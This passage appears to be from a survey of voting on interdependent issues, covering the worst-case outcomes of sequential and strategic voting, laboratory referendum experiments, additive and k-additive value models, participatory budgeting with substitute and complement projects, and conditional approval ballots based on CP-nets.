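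| Voters' preferences | Honest voting | Strategic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | – | 7th |
| Each option depends only on earlier ones | 32nd to 64th | 7th to 10th |
| Separable | 32nd to 64th | 32nd to 64th |
| Earlier options always matter more | 769th | 769th |

In the top row, every voter ranks the winner among the worst seven outcomes, and they would all prefer any of 969 others. In the second row, strategic voting makes the worst case much worse even though voters take the options in a sensible order. Xia and colleagues also construct an electorate in which every order leads to the same very bad outcome, so choosing the order at random doesn't always help.

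These are worst cases, and the calculations don't show how common they are. The calculations also assume that everyone knows everyone else's preferences, which is more plausible for a committee than for a city. With only two options, the problem is much smaller, because at least one voter always ranks the winner first or second.

### Laboratory evidence

In *Voting behavior in one-shot and iterative multiple referenda* (2024), Grandi, Lang and colleagues tested how people vote on two linked questions. Their 147 participants voted on the row and the column of a payoff table, and the majority on each question determined which cell the group was paid from. Participants saw only their own payoffs. In four elections, groups of seven voted once. In five others, groups of three, five or seven voted repeatedly and saw the vote counts after each round. Those elections ended when the same outcome came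 up three times in a row, or after 12 rounds.

Participants often had to choose between a risky answer that could lead to their best or worst outcome and a safer one that led to something in between. Depending on the election, 63% to 82% of them chose the risky answer, which matched their favorite outcome. As Grandi and colleagues note, participants may simply have found their favorite cell and voted for its row and column. But they took the risk more often when the best outcome paid relatively more, so at least some were weighing the payoffs. Lang and Xia mention a 1978 experiment by Plott and Levine that also supports the assumption of optimistic voting.

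Eight of the nine elections had a Condorcet winner. Groups chose it this often:

| Election | Group size | First or only vote | Final vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (separable preferences) | 7 | 24% | – |
| 2 | 7 | 19% | – |
| 3 | 7 | 24% | – |
| 4 | 7 | 5% | – |
| 5 | 3 | 35% | 49% |
| 6 | 7 | 24% | 24% |
| 7 | 7 | 52% | 29% |
| 8 | 5 | 29% | 18% |

Linked questions can't fully explain these low figures, because the Condorcet winner won only 24% of the time in the first election, which had none. Everyone's preferences in that election were separable, and the Condorcet winner would have won every time if all participants had voted for their favorite outcome. But a quarter of them voted against their own interests on at least one question, and the correct majorities were only four to three, so one mistake could change the result.

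Repeated voting raised the average payoff in four of the five elections and left it unchanged in the fifth, but it had no consistent effect on how often the Condorcet winner won. The seventh election helps to explain the difference. With one row and one column as the status quo, its payoffs look much like those in the town with the pool and the court:

| Voters | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both |
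|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If everyone votes for her favorite outcome, both options pass and the group earns 9 points in total. B alone, the Condorcet winner, earns 23, and A alone earns 22. Between the first and last rounds, the number of groups choosing B alone fell from 11 of 21 to 6. The average payoff still rose, so more groups must have ended with A alone. Those groups failed to choose the Condorcet winner but earned only one point less than they would have with B alone. Grandi and colleagues likewise conclude that repeated voting helped mainly by steering groups away from bad outcomes.

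Participants responded modestly to close votes. They changed their vote 46% of the time (200 of 432 cases) when doing so could have improved the last result for them, and 36% of the time (187 of 520) when it could only have made that result worse. They had just seen these ties, whereas the exposure problem requires them to reason about ties they only imagine.

Grandi and colleagues chose elections in which voting once was likely to go badly, so repeated voting would probably help less in ordinary ones. Repeated voting could also continue forever without settling on an outcome, as in Ahn and Oliveros's electorate with four rankings if voters reacted to each result. This is one reason to limit the number of rounds. *Convergence of Multi-Issue Iterative Voting under Uncertainty* (2023) models repeated votes on several issues when voters are unsure how others are currently voting. It covers voters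 whose views on each issue depend only on earlier issues, the same restriction that makes honest sequential voting safer.

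## Models that give a numerical value to each combination

Yes-or-no votes record which side people are on but not how much they care. Some models give each combination of options a number for each voter, add the numbers across voters, and choose the combination with the highest total. A group using this rule can accept two options separately but reject them together, or the reverse, only if its members' interaction terms do not sum to zero. If they do sum to zero, the total for the pair equals the total for A plus the total for B, so two options with positive totals also have a positive total together. In Hasen and Matsusaka's example, a majority rejects each of two projects but passes the package. A group that added up values would adopt both projects, whether it considered them together or separately, because each brings a net gain.

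These values are hard to collect. Ten options have 1,023 possible combinations besides the status quo, and no voter will put a value on each.

### Values for single options and pairs

The simplest model is additive, so the value of a set of options is the sum of their separate values. The pairwise model adds an interaction term for every pair in the set:

*v*(S) = sum of *v*(i) for each option in S + sum of *s*(i, j) for each pair in S

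*Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025), a paper on negotiations over many linked issues, draws this model as a network. Each option is a point with its own value, and a line between two points represents their interaction term. The network for an additive model has no lines.

Suppose a city can afford two of three projects, each of which costs one unit. Summed over all residents, the projects are worth 10, 9 and 6 on their own, and the interaction terms are *s*(1,2) = −8, *s*(1,3) = 1 and *s*(2,3) = 0.

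| Projects | Sum of separate values | Interaction | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 19 | −8 | 11 |
| 1 and 3 | 16 | +1 | 17 |
| 2 and 3 | 15 | 0 | 15 |

Additive counting picks projects 1 and 2, the worst of the three pairs. Projects 1 and 2 might be playgrounds on the same street, and project 3 might be a footpath that makes the first playground slightly easier to reach.

The city needs only the total of each interaction term, not how it varies between residents. If one resident sees two projects as complements (*s* = +4) and another sees them as substitutes (*s* = −4), the two terms cancel exactly, though they may not cancel in a majority vote.

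### When pairs are not enough

Three roadworks projects might each close one of the three roads into a neighborhood. Closing any two causes little trouble, but closing all three cuts the neighborhood off. *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* (Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues, 2023) gives numbers that fit this case. Three options are worth 1, 2 and 3, every pair is worth the sum of its parts, and all three together are worth −4. Someone who checked only the pairs would find no interaction and would expect the full set to be worth 6. The difference of −10 comes from an interaction among all three options.

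Every way of assigning values to sets breaks down into such terms, and there is only one way to do it (with "none of them" at zero). The values of single options fix the single terms. Each pair term is then whatever the single terms leave unexplained in the value of that pair, and each three-way term is whatever the singles and pairs leave unexplained. For three options:

*m*(1,2,3) = *v*(1,2,3) − [*v*(1,2) + *v*(1,3) + *v*(2,3)] + [*v*(1) + *v*(2) + *v*(3)]

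With the roadworks numbers, this is −4 − 12 + 6 = −10. The general formula is the Möbius transform, which Miranda, Grabisch and Gil (2007), in *Axiomatic structure of k-additive capacities*, state for sets of any size:

*m*(S) = sum over every subset T of S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × *v*(T)

Here |S| is the number of options in S. For two options, the formula gives *v*(both) − *v*(A) − *v*(B), which is *s*. Adding up the terms for all the subsets of S gives back *v*(S), so the two descriptions contain the same information. This also means that no choice of pair terms could reproduce the roadworks example.

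A model is *k*-additive if it has no terms for sets of more than *k* options. The additive model is 1-additive, and the pairwise model is 2-additive. A larger *k* allows more kinds of preference but requires more numbers:

| Largest set with its own term | Numbers needed for 10 options |
|---|---|
| One option | 10 |
| Two options | 55 |
| Three options | 175 |
| Ten options | 1,023 |

*RIGA* (2023), which covers choices with several objectives, gives the formula for the second row as (*n*² + *n*)/2. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026) counts one fewer because its scale fixes the value of the full set at 1. Gilbert and colleagues avoid choosing *k* by including only the terms that a person's stated preferences require. Their example has a fourth option, worth 4, that does not interact with the others. Their model needs five numbers for this example, compared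 with 14 for a full model with terms for up to three options.

Pair terms alone can also give the wrong benefit when options are close substitutes. Suppose the college in the earlier example could build more than two garages, any one of which brings the whole benefit of 10. Each pair still has an interaction term of −10. With only individual values and pair terms, the model gives three garages a benefit of 30 − 30 = 0 and four garages a benefit of 40 − 60 = −20. The correct benefit is 10 in both cases. For three garages, the model needs a three-way term of +10 to reach it, even though the garages are not complements.

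### Submodular and supermodular values

Because the signs of higher terms are hard to interpret, researchers often define substitutes and complements in larger sets by how much value an option adds to those already in place. A value function is submodular if an option never adds more as other options are put in place, and supermodular if it never adds less. An additive function is both, since each option always adds the same amount. With only two options, a function is submodular when *s* ≤ 0 and supermodular when *s* ≥ 0.

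The garages are submodular, because the first adds 10 and each later one adds nothing. The roadworks are also submodular, because the last closure adds far less than it would alone. The city's three projects are neither submodular nor supermodular, because project 1 adds 10 by itself, 2 if the city has already chosen project 2, and 11 if it has already chosen project 3.

In *Submodular Participatory Budgeting*, Yuan and Tang (2024) use this property to extend the standard theory of participatory budgeting, where residents vote on city projects. They point out that two playgrounds in one neighborhood may not be worth twice as much as one. Their model covers any pattern of substitutes but excludes complements, which they leave for future work.

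### One interaction rule for everyone

In participatory budgeting, most cities use approval ballots, on which residents tick the projects they support. The city then funds projects in order of support, skipping any that no longer fit the budget. *Participatory Budgeting with Project Interactions*, by Jain, Sornat and Talmon, describes two ways this can waste money. Residents who want a school may tick two sites on neighboring roads, and the city may build both schools when one would do. Residents who live further away may want a school only if the city also improves the road to it, but the city may build the school without improving the road.

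The model sorts the projects into groups and applies a function *f* within each group. If the city funds *i* of the projects that a voter ticked in a group, she gets a value of *f*(*i*) from that group, and her total value is the sum over all groups. If the projects in a group don't interact, *f* is a straight line. If they are substitutes, each further project adds no more value than the one before, and if they are complements, it adds no less.

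In an example with six projects, the first group contains *a*, *b* and *c*, the second contains *d* and *e*, and *f* is on its own. Each project costs 1 and the budget is 3. Voter 1 ticks *a*, *b* and *c*, while voter 2 ticks *a*, *d* and *f*. In a plain count, *a* gets two votes and *b*, *c*, *d* and *f* get one each, so every set made up of *a* and two of those four ties for first place.

Suppose projects in the same group are substitutes, and the first is worth 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3. The best set is then *a*, *d* and *f*, which is worth 1 to voter 1 and 3 to voter 2. If they are complements and *i* projects are together worth *i*², the best set is *a*, *b* and *c*, which is worth 9 to voter 1 and 1 to voter 2. With the same ballots, which voter gets more depends on a function that neither of them chose.

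The organizers therefore have a lot of power. Jain and colleagues assume that the groups are given, and suggest that a mayor, a city council or a separate election could set them. They use the same function for all voters and groups to simplify the presentation, though some of their methods also work when the functions differ.

Finding the best set is easy if *f* is a straight line. For any other *f*, Jain and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for every large case. Their proof uses a network in which each project is a point and each voter is a line between the two projects she ticked, with the same number of lines at every point. An ideal choice of ten projects would be ten points with no lines between them if the projects are substitutes, or ten points that all connect to one another if they are complements. Finding either kind of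 set in a large network is a classic hard problem.

Actual ballots are usually small enough that this doesn't matter. Most elections on Stanford University's participatory budgeting platform had fewer than 20 projects, which leaves at most about a million sets to check. On longer ballots, the size of the largest group matters more than the total number of projects. If *f* takes only whole-number values, a computer can go through the groups one by one, try every subset within each, and record the cheapest way to reach each total value.

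Approximate answers are also easier to find for substitutes. A fast method can guarantee at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible total. When a project from a group is worth nothing without a partner, no fast method can guarantee any fixed share of the best total, under a standard assumption about computation. For example, suppose a city can fund two of three projects: a bench worth 1 and two halves of a bridge, which are worth 10 together and nothing apart. If it picks the most valuable project first, it chooses the bench and can no longer fund both halves of the bridge.

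### Letting voters declare substitutes

*Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Substitute Projects* (Fairstein, Meir and Gal, 2021) lets each voter sort the projects she wants into her own groups of substitutes. In its opening example, a city with a serious parking problem can afford four projects, and residents can choose from four parking lots, a playground and a library. With ordinary ballots, the city would probably build all four parking lots, although two would solve most of the problem and leave money for the playground and the library.

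To count the new ballots, they adapt Rule X, now better known as the Method of Equal Shares. It works as follows:

1. Divide the budget equally among the voters.
2. For each project, find the lowest price per unit of value at which its supporters can cover the cost. Each pays in proportion to the value she gets, up to what she has left.
3. Fund the project with the lowest such price and deduct the payments.
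4. Repeat until the voters can't afford any remaining project.

Rule X uses the same values throughout. Before each round, the new version, Substitute Rule X, recalculates how much each remaining project would add for each voter.

They illustrate the difference with two voters and a budget of 2. Both voters want *a*, which costs 1.1, and *b* and *c*, which cost 1 each. Voter 1 also wants *d* and voter 2 also wants *e*, which cost 1/3 each. Voter 1 sees *c* and *d* as substitutes, and voter 2 sees *b* and *e* as substitutes. The first project from a group is worth 1 to a voter, and a second is worth 0.2.

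Both rules start by funding *d* and *e*. Rule X then funds *c*, because it is cheaper than *a* and appears to have just as much support. But voter 1 already has *d*, so the total value is only 3.2. Under Substitute Rule X, *c* is now worth little to voter 1 and *b* little to voter 2, so the rule funds *a* instead, for a total of 4.

Rule X is attractive because it treats groups of voters proportionally. Its guarantee, called extended justified representation, applies when a group's share of the budget could pay for a set of projects that all its members want. At least one member must then get at least as many projects she wants as the set contains. Fairstein and colleagues weaken this guarantee by counting only sets in which no member sees any two projects as substitutes. Otherwise, a group that wants just one of four parking lots, no matter which, could be entitled to all four.

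Even this weaker guarantee can fail under Substitute Rule X. In one counterexample, three voters want all five projects and have a budget of 3. Projects *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* cost 1 each, and *e* costs about 1.09. Project *a* is a substitute for *d* to the first voter, for *c* to the second and for *b* to the third. Once a tie-break selects *a*, each of *b*, *c* and *d* is worth less to one of the voters, so *e* offers the best value for money. Buying *e* leaves too little money for a third project. The voters get only two projects, although they could have afforded *b*, *c* and *d*, no two of which are substitutes for any voter.

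Fairstein and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds if all voters group the projects in the same way. This is a substantial restriction, since the ballot was meant to let voters group projects differently. The guarantee is also based on the number of projects a voter gets rather than their value to her, so two parking lots count as two projects even if she needed only one.

One test of Substitute Rule X used simulated elections with 100 voters and 100 projects at random points on a square. Each voter wanted the ten nearest projects and saw those in the same category as substitutes. With 25 categories and enough money for 20 projects, Substitute Rule X produced a higher total value than Rule X in 55% of 1,000 elections and a lower one in 9%. The two rules were about equally likely to leave fewer voters with nothing they wanted (16% and 15% of elections).

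The test favored Substitute Rule X because the researchers judged the outcomes with the same value function that the rule used. In that function, each further substitute was worth a hundredth as much as the first. The researchers acknowledge that other functions could have given different results. The rule's advantage also shrank when there were more categories, since each voter then had fewer substitutes.

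### Asking about complements as well

Goyal, Sarmasarkar and Goel (2023), in *A Mechanism for Participatory Budgeting With Funding Constraints and Project Interactions*, propose a ballot that covers both kinds of interaction. The organizers divide the projects into groups, such as public safety or sport. For each group, a voter does three things:

- She says how much of the budget the group should get.
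- She ticks the projects she supports.
- She says whether those projects are complements.

If she answers no to the last question, her value from the group is the total cost of the projects she ticked that the city funds, up to the amount she allotted. If she answers yes, she gets that value only if the city funds every project she ticked, and otherwise gets nothing.

One of their examples is a neighborhood that could get more streetlights, more police officers or both. If each costs 50, four residents could express their views like this:

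| Resident's view | Ticks | Allots | Complements? | Lights | Police | Both | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | Both | 50 | No | 50 | 50 | 50 | −50 |
| One is useless without the other | Both | 100 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 100 | +100 |
| Each is useful regardless | Both | 100 | No | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Only the lights are useful | Lights | 50 | No | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

On an approval ballot, the first three residents would look the same.

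The ballot also lets voters tick at most one of a set of projects that can't coexist, such as a wider car lane and a bike lane on the same narrow street. Cities can set minimum and maximum spending for categories of project, provided that any two categories either don't overlap or fit one inside the other, like departments within a district. These limits apply to the outcome, not to the votes. Goyal and colleagues argue against restricting votes. They mention a 2020 budgeting exercise in Austin, Texas, where some groups objected that the online tool limited how much they could cut from the police budget. The city ran a follow-up without those limits.

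Finding the best set of projects is again NP-hard, but the method that goes through the groups one by one still works. Each project added to the largest group roughly doubles the computation, so groups of five or ten projects are easy to handle.

A more serious weakness is that voters can gain by lying about interactions. Suppose six projects cost 1 each, the budget is 3, and the groups are projects 1 to 3 and projects 4 to 6. Two voters want projects 1, 2 and 4, and a third wants 3, 5 and 6. If everyone is honest, the city funds 1, 2 and 4, and the third voter gets nothing. But she can tick projects 1, 2 and 3, allot them the whole budget and call them complements. Her ballot credits that set with a value of 3, which raises its total to 7, compared with 6 for the honest result. The city then funds projects 1, 2 and 3, so she gets one project she wants. Without interactions, and with projects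 of equal cost, honest voting is always a best strategy under this system, even with the spending limits.

The ballot also doesn't let a voter say that two projects in a group are complements and a third could replace both, or that two projects work best together but are still of some use apart. Goyal and colleagues believed that the ballot takes about as much effort as existing ballots, but they had not tested it on voters.

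None of the three budgeting models can represent the bond voter, who would rather have neither measure than both, because they all assume that funding another project never makes a voter worse off. This assumption makes sense if the city will spend a fixed budget anyway and only has to decide how. But it rules out separate-only approval, because it implies that no voter ever prefers the status quo to a package.

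### What the extra terms cost

Interactions make the best outcome harder to compute, even when a model includes only interactions between pairs. With additive values and equal costs, a city can fund the projects with the highest totals. With pair terms, the worth of each project depends on which others are funded. Checking every way to fund 25 of 50 projects would mean comparing about 126 trillion sets. Methods that work group by group avoid this only because they assume that projects in different groups never interact.

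Voters also have to supply more information. *What Should We Optimize in Participatory Budgeting?* (2021) says that getting numerical values from voters, even for single projects, is impractical or infeasible in many real settings. Approval ballots are much easier, but *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* warns that voters may leave a project unticked because they oppose it or because they are indifferent. So if a voter leaves A unticked, the ballot doesn't establish the sign of *v*(A) or the size of *s*.

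Yuan and Tang calculate how much a group can lose by relying on simpler ballots, such as one on which voters tick every project whose value on its own reaches a set level. They measure the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best possible total value to the average total that the counting rule achieves. With *m* projects, distortion grows at most in proportion to log *m* / (1 − *c*), where *c* measures how much of a project's value the others can take away. The limit is therefore higher for stronger substitutes. For additive values, *c* is 0. If other projects can take away half of a project's value, *c* is 0.5 and the limit doubles. If one project can make another worthless, as with the garages, *c* is 1 and the formula gives no limit.

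Adding values across people also requires a common scale, which the models assume. Jain and colleagues set the first increase above zero at 1 for everyone. Goyal and colleagues measure value by a project's cost, so a voter who ticks an expensive project counts for more than one who ticks a cheap one. Yuan and Tang set each voter's value for all the projects together at 1, for fairness.

Scaling each person's values so that the full set of options is worth 1 gives more weight to people who see the options as substitutes. Suppose two residents each value one garage at 10. The first thinks further garages are useless and values three at 10, while the second values three at 30. After scaling, one garage is worth 1 to the first resident and only 1/3 to the second, although both originally valued it at 10.

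### Additive values in current theory

Much of the theory of committees and budgets published in 2026 still assumes additive values, meaning that a voter's value for a set is the sum of her values for its members. Boehmer and Dierking (2026), in *Single-Winner Voting on Matchings*, describe this as the typical assumption in work on electing committees and on voting over several issues. *A General Theory of Proportionality with Additive Utilities* (2026) allows a very wide range of rules about which sets of candidates can win, but it still assumes additive values. *The Complexity of Justified Representation with Additive Utilities* (2026) and *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities* (2026) do too.

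Additive values improve on plain approvals because they let voters say how much they want each project, but they can make a poor outcome look fair. In *Strengthening Proportionality in Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities*, Neoh and Teh (2026) study a guarantee called full justified representation. It requires that if a group's share of the budget could buy a set of projects worth at least a given amount to every member, at least one member gets at least that amount from the outcome.

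Suppose a group's share would pay for four projects, and each member values a parking lot at 10 and a playground and a library at 6 each. If these values are added, four parking lots are worth 40 to each member, the most the group could get, so they satisfy the guarantee. But if nobody needs more than one lot, the four are worth only 10 to each member. One lot, the playground and the library would be worth 22 and cost less.

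The assumption also affects how researchers define efficiency. In *Fractional Pareto-Optimality in Multiwinner Voting*, Becker, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) compare each committee with hypothetical ones that can include fractions of candidates, with half a candidate worth half as much. They argue that this exposes committees that seem efficient only because the options are coarse, for example when a funding body could split projects into equal parts and fund them separately. Valuing half a project at half the whole is reasonable for road repairs but not for a bridge, because half a bridge is worth nothing.

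Complements have received the least attention. The survey *Participatory Budgeting* (2020) noted that most models treated projects as independent or as substitutes, and called complements an interesting challenge.

One reason to assume additive values is that the problems are hard to solve even then. Neoh and Teh note that finding an outcome with full justified representation is NP-hard with additive values, and they get a fast method by relaxing the guarantee by up to one project.

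Boehmer and Dierking show that other assumptions can make the best outcome much harder to compute. In their model, each manager at a company names a favorite way to assign interns to jobs. If a manager's satisfaction rises by the same amount for each of her pairings that the company adopts, the assignment with the highest total satisfaction is easy to find. The problem becomes NP-complete if she is fully satisfied when the company adopts any one of her pairings, which makes them perfect substitutes, or if she is satisfied only when it adopts them all, which makes them perfect complements.

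## Ballots that let voters state conditions or choose among packages

A voter can express views about combinations of options without giving them numerical ratings. She can vote on the combinations themselves or attach conditions to her answers, such as yes to a stadium if the team comes and no otherwise.

### Voting on whole combinations

For two options, Brams and colleagues suggest two ways to vote directly on the four outcomes. Under approval voting, a voter ticks every outcome she finds acceptable, and the outcome with the most ticks wins. The bond voter can tick the two outcomes in which only one bond issue passes, and the prison voter can tick "both" and "neither". Under the Borda count, a voter ranks the four outcomes, giving them 3, 2, 1 and 0 points from best to worst, and the outcome with the highest total wins.

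Either method would help the five-voter town that approved a pool and a tennis court although four of the five ranked having both last. If each voter ticks her top two outcomes, the results are:

| Outcome | Ticks | Borda points |
|---|---|---|
| Pool alone | 5 | 12 |
| Court alone | 4 | 11 |
| Neither | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 1 | 3 |

A full ranking still doesn't show how much voters care. In Hasen and Matsusaka's three-voter example, the Borda count picks "neither" whether the package would benefit or harm the group.

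Yes-no voting, another method from Brams and Fishburn, keeps the ordinary questions but changes how the answers are counted. A voter answers yes, answers no or leaves a blank, and her ballot supports every combination that contains all her yeses and none of her noes. Brams and Fishburn (1992) proposed the same kind of ballot for choosing a governing coalition of parties. A yes to A and a blank for B supports both "A alone" and "both". By answering one question and leaving the other blank, a voter can support four of the six possible pairs of outcomes. She can't support "A alone or B alone" or "both or neither", the pairs that the bond voter and the prison voter want.

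Brams and colleagues tried this count on nearly 1.7 million ballots from Los Angeles County in 1990, using three propositions on forests, water projects and parks. In the ordinary count, the county's voters passed the forest and park measures and narrowly rejected the water measure. Only 5.9% voted for that combination, while 25.8% voted yes on all three and 25.3% voted no on all three. Under yes-no voting, passing all three would have won, with about 549,000 supporting ballots compared with about 202,000 for the actual result.

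Brams and colleagues call the actual result a dubious compromise, but the ballots aren't enough to show whether it was. The result differs from passing all three measures only on the water measure, which 43.8% of voters opposed and 42.2% favored. If those voters had separable preferences, more of them would prefer the actual result to passing all three. Counting votes for whole combinations misses this kind of support because it leaves out voters who rank an outcome second.

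The length of the list is a bigger obstacle. Each added option doubles it, because every existing outcome can occur with or without the new option. Three options give eight outcomes, and the 28 statewide propositions on California's 1990 ballot give more than 268 million. Brams and colleagues think ranking more than eight outcomes is probably too much to ask of voters. They suggest sorting the 28 propositions into about ten groups of related ones. Eight groups of three and two groups of two would put 72 outcomes on the ballot.

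Someone would have to choose which propositions to group together, and voters could not express any interaction between propositions in different groups. Xia, Lang and Ying, in *Sequential voting rules and multiple elections paradoxes*, call the grouping a very problematic choice for the chair. They also warn against asking each voter only for her favorite combination, because with many options and few voters, each combination might get at most one vote.

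### Conditional preferences

Approving whole combinations has another weakness. Barrot and Lang's *Conditional and Sequential Approval Voting on Combinatorial Domains* illustrates it with a group choosing a shared menu. One diner hates fish and beer, so she approves only menus with neither. If the group chooses fish, none of her approved menus can win, and her ballot has no influence on the drink, even though she still doesn't want beer.

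Conditional statements avoid this problem and can be much shorter than a list of outcomes. A CP-net, or conditional preference network, is a way of writing them down that comes from artificial intelligence. It has two parts. The dependency graph has a point for each option and an arrow from A to B if, as Endriss defines it, the voter sometimes needs to know the result on A before she can decide what she wants on B. A table for each option then gives her preference for every possible result on the options that point to it. For the voter who wants a stadium only if a sports team comes, the graph has one arrow, from team to stadium, and the tables contain three statements:

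- Team: yes rather than no.
- Stadium, if the team comes: yes rather than no.
- Stadium, if the team doesn't come: no rather than yes.

Each statement compares two outcomes that differ in only one option. Here the comparisons together give a full ranking: both, team alone, neither, stadium alone. For ten options that each depend on at most one other, 20 statements are enough, whereas a full ranking would list 1,024 outcomes.

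A CP-net is more compact than a full ranking, but it omits trade-offs between options. Suppose a voter wants A and doesn't want B, whatever happens to the other. Her CP-net ranks A alone first and B alone last, but it doesn't show whether she prefers both or neither, which depends on whether getting A matters more to her than avoiding B.

The bond voter's CP-net has the same gap. She wants each bond issue if the other fails and opposes it if the other passes. She therefore prefers passing either one alone to passing neither or both, but her statements don't compare "neither" with "both". So the same CP-net fits a voter who would reject the pair and one who would accept it reluctantly. Her graph also contains a loop, since her preference on each bond issue depends on the other. Xia, Lang and Ying follow the usual practice of ruling out loops, which excludes both the bond voter and the prison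 voter.

### Counting disappointments

Barrot and Lang combine conditions with approval voting. On a conditional approval ballot, a voter states, for each option, which other options her answer depends on. For each combination of results on those other options, she marks every answer she would accept. An outcome disappoints her on an option if she would not accept that option's result given the outcome's other results.

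The conditional minisum rule counts these disappointments over all voters and options and picks the outcome with the lowest total:

total for outcome *x* = sum over voters *i* of the number of options on which *x* disappoints *i*

If no voter states a condition, the rule gives the same result as ordinary approval voting on each option separately, which for yes-or-no options is a majority vote.

In the town, voters 1 and 2 most want the pool alone, voters 3 and 4 most want the court alone, and voter 5 wants both. On ordinary ballots, each voter simply answers in line with her favorite outcome. On conditional ballots, voters 1 to 4 can each ask for the pool if the court fails but not if it passes, and for the court if the pool fails but not if it passes. Voter 5 says yes to both in either case. Each entry below is the number of disappointments per voter:

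| Ballot | Neither | Pool alone | Court alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary:** voters 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Voters 3 and 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Voter 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total for the town | 6 | 5 | 5 | **4** |
| **Conditional:** voters 1 to 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Voter 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total for the town | 10 | **1** | **1** | 8 |

With ordinary ballots, the town builds both facilities. When voters can state conditions, building both disappoints each of the first four voters twice, because she didn't want the pool if the town built the court, or the court if it built the pool. The pool alone and the court alone tie for first place, and either is much better for the town than both.

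The tie arises because the conditional ballots don't show which facility each of the four prefers. With two options, an outcome can disappoint a voter zero, one or two times, so no ballot can express a strict ranking of all four outcomes. These ballots also count "neither" and "both" as equally bad, although all four voters prefer "neither". A voter could correct this by accepting either answer on the pool if the court fails, which lowers the disappointment count for "neither" to 1, but few people would think of doing that.

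The rule also gives every option equal weight, which can reverse a voter's preference. Suppose she wants the team in any case, but wants a stadium and a train station only if the team comes. Getting only the team disappoints her on two options, while getting none of the three disappoints her on one. The rule therefore ranks getting nothing above getting only the team, even though she would rather have the team. Barrot and Lang show that a conditional ballot and the matching CP-net can in this way rank two outcomes in opposite orders.

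Voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their conditions, and Barrot and Lang prove that this is possible even with two options. In the town example, voter 1 can break the tie in favor of the pool by hiding her condition and voting yes to the pool and no to the court. But this backfires if all four voters do the same for their favorite facility, because the ballots become the ordinary ones and the town builds both.

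### Finding the winning outcome

With few options, a computer can check every outcome. For longer ballots, Barrot and Lang prove that finding the lowest total is NP-complete, even if each voter states only one dependency. They also show how to translate the problem into a standard form that existing software can often solve.

Amanatidis, Lampis and colleagues prove in *On the Tractability Landscape of the Conditional Minisum Approval Voting Rule* (2024) that, under a common assumption about computation, no method can in general be much faster than checking every outcome. Any fast method therefore has to limit what voters can put on their ballots.

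One possible limit is on the global dependency graph, which combines the arrows from all the ballots and ignores their direction. Markakis and Papasotiropoulos (2022), in *On the Complexity of Winner Determination and Strategic Control*, consider ballots on which each option depends on at most one other. They prove that a fast method exists for a class of such graphs if, and under a standard assumption only if, the graphs have bounded treewidth. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree, which has no loops. The condition holds if the options form a line, each depending on the one before, or all depend on one central decision.

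Organizers would find this limit hard to enforce, because simple ballots can combine into a complicated graph. If 100 options are laid out in a 10-by-10 square, one voter could link each option to the next in its row, and another could link each to the next in its column. Each voter's graph is a set of lines, but the combined graph is a grid, and the treewidth of a grid grows with its size.

Amanatidis and colleagues therefore look for restrictions that organizers can apply to each ballot. The simplest covers yes-or-no options and lets a voter ask for an option only if the options it depends on pass, or oppose it only if they fail. The prison voter fits this pattern because he wants both measures or neither, but the bond voter doesn't because she wants each bond issue only if the other fails. With this restriction, the winner is easy to compute. Without it, the problem is NP-hard even if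 each option depends on at most one other. Under this voting rule, then, substitutes make the winner harder to compute than complements do. Complements caused more difficulty in the budgeting models that assign numerical values, but those models also included a spending limit.

Another limit allows both kinds of condition. Each option may depend on at most one other, and each voter must choose a small set of key options that includes at least one end of every arrow on her ballot. For example, a resident might pick two major projects and state how each affects a long list of smaller ones. The outcome can then be computed quickly if there are few voters, or if many voters share a few dependency graphs. A city could keep the number of graphs small by printing two or three for residents to choose from, but many residents might find that none matched their views.

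Markakis and Papasotiropoulos prove that, unless P = NP, no fast approximation method can in general guarantee a total within any fixed multiple of the lowest one. This is because it is already hard to tell whether some outcome would disappoint nobody. Such an outcome has a total of zero, and any multiple of zero is zero, so the method would have to find a perfect outcome whenever one exists.

They do find guarantees for yes-or-no options when each option depends on at most one other and all conditional answers have the same form. For each linked pair, there are four possible results, and the guarantee depends on how many of them satisfy the voter:

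| Results that satisfy the voter | Guarantee with *m* options |
|---|---|
| One of four | At most 1.1037 times the lowest total |
| Two of four, with the answers always matching or always opposite | Lowest total times a factor that grows like log *m* |
| Three of four | Lowest total times a factor that grows like log *m* × log log *m* |

The bond voter and the prison voter both belong in the second row. An election that mixed the three forms would have no guarantee.

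Barrot and Lang also propose a sequential version, which decides the options one at a time and is fast to compute. With *m* yes-or-no options, its total can be up to *m* times the lowest possible total. Amanatidis and colleagues leave experiments with real voting data to future work, so it is unclear how often these worst cases would arise or how well voters would cope with the ballots.

### A fair share for minorities

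The outcome with the lowest total can also disappoint some voters more than others. Barrot and Lang give an example with 19 diners. Meat with red wine is one of two menus that tie for the lowest total, with 13 disappointments, but three diners dislike both the dish and the drink. Fish with beer has a total of 19 and disappoints each diner once. An alternative rule, conditional minimax, minimizes the number of disappointments for the worst-off voter, so it chooses fish with beer.

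When a group makes many decisions, a minority may want to win a share of them rather than be protected from the worst case. In *Proportionality Guarantees in Elections with Interdependent Issues*, Brill, Markakis and colleagues describe three yes-or-no decisions where two-thirds of voters want yes on all three and one-third want no on all three. Majority voting gives three yeses, but two yeses and one no might be fairer.

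They measure proportionality with a number α between 0 and 1. A rule is α-proportional if every group of voters has at least one member who is satisfied on more than

α × *r* × (the group's share of the electorate) − 1

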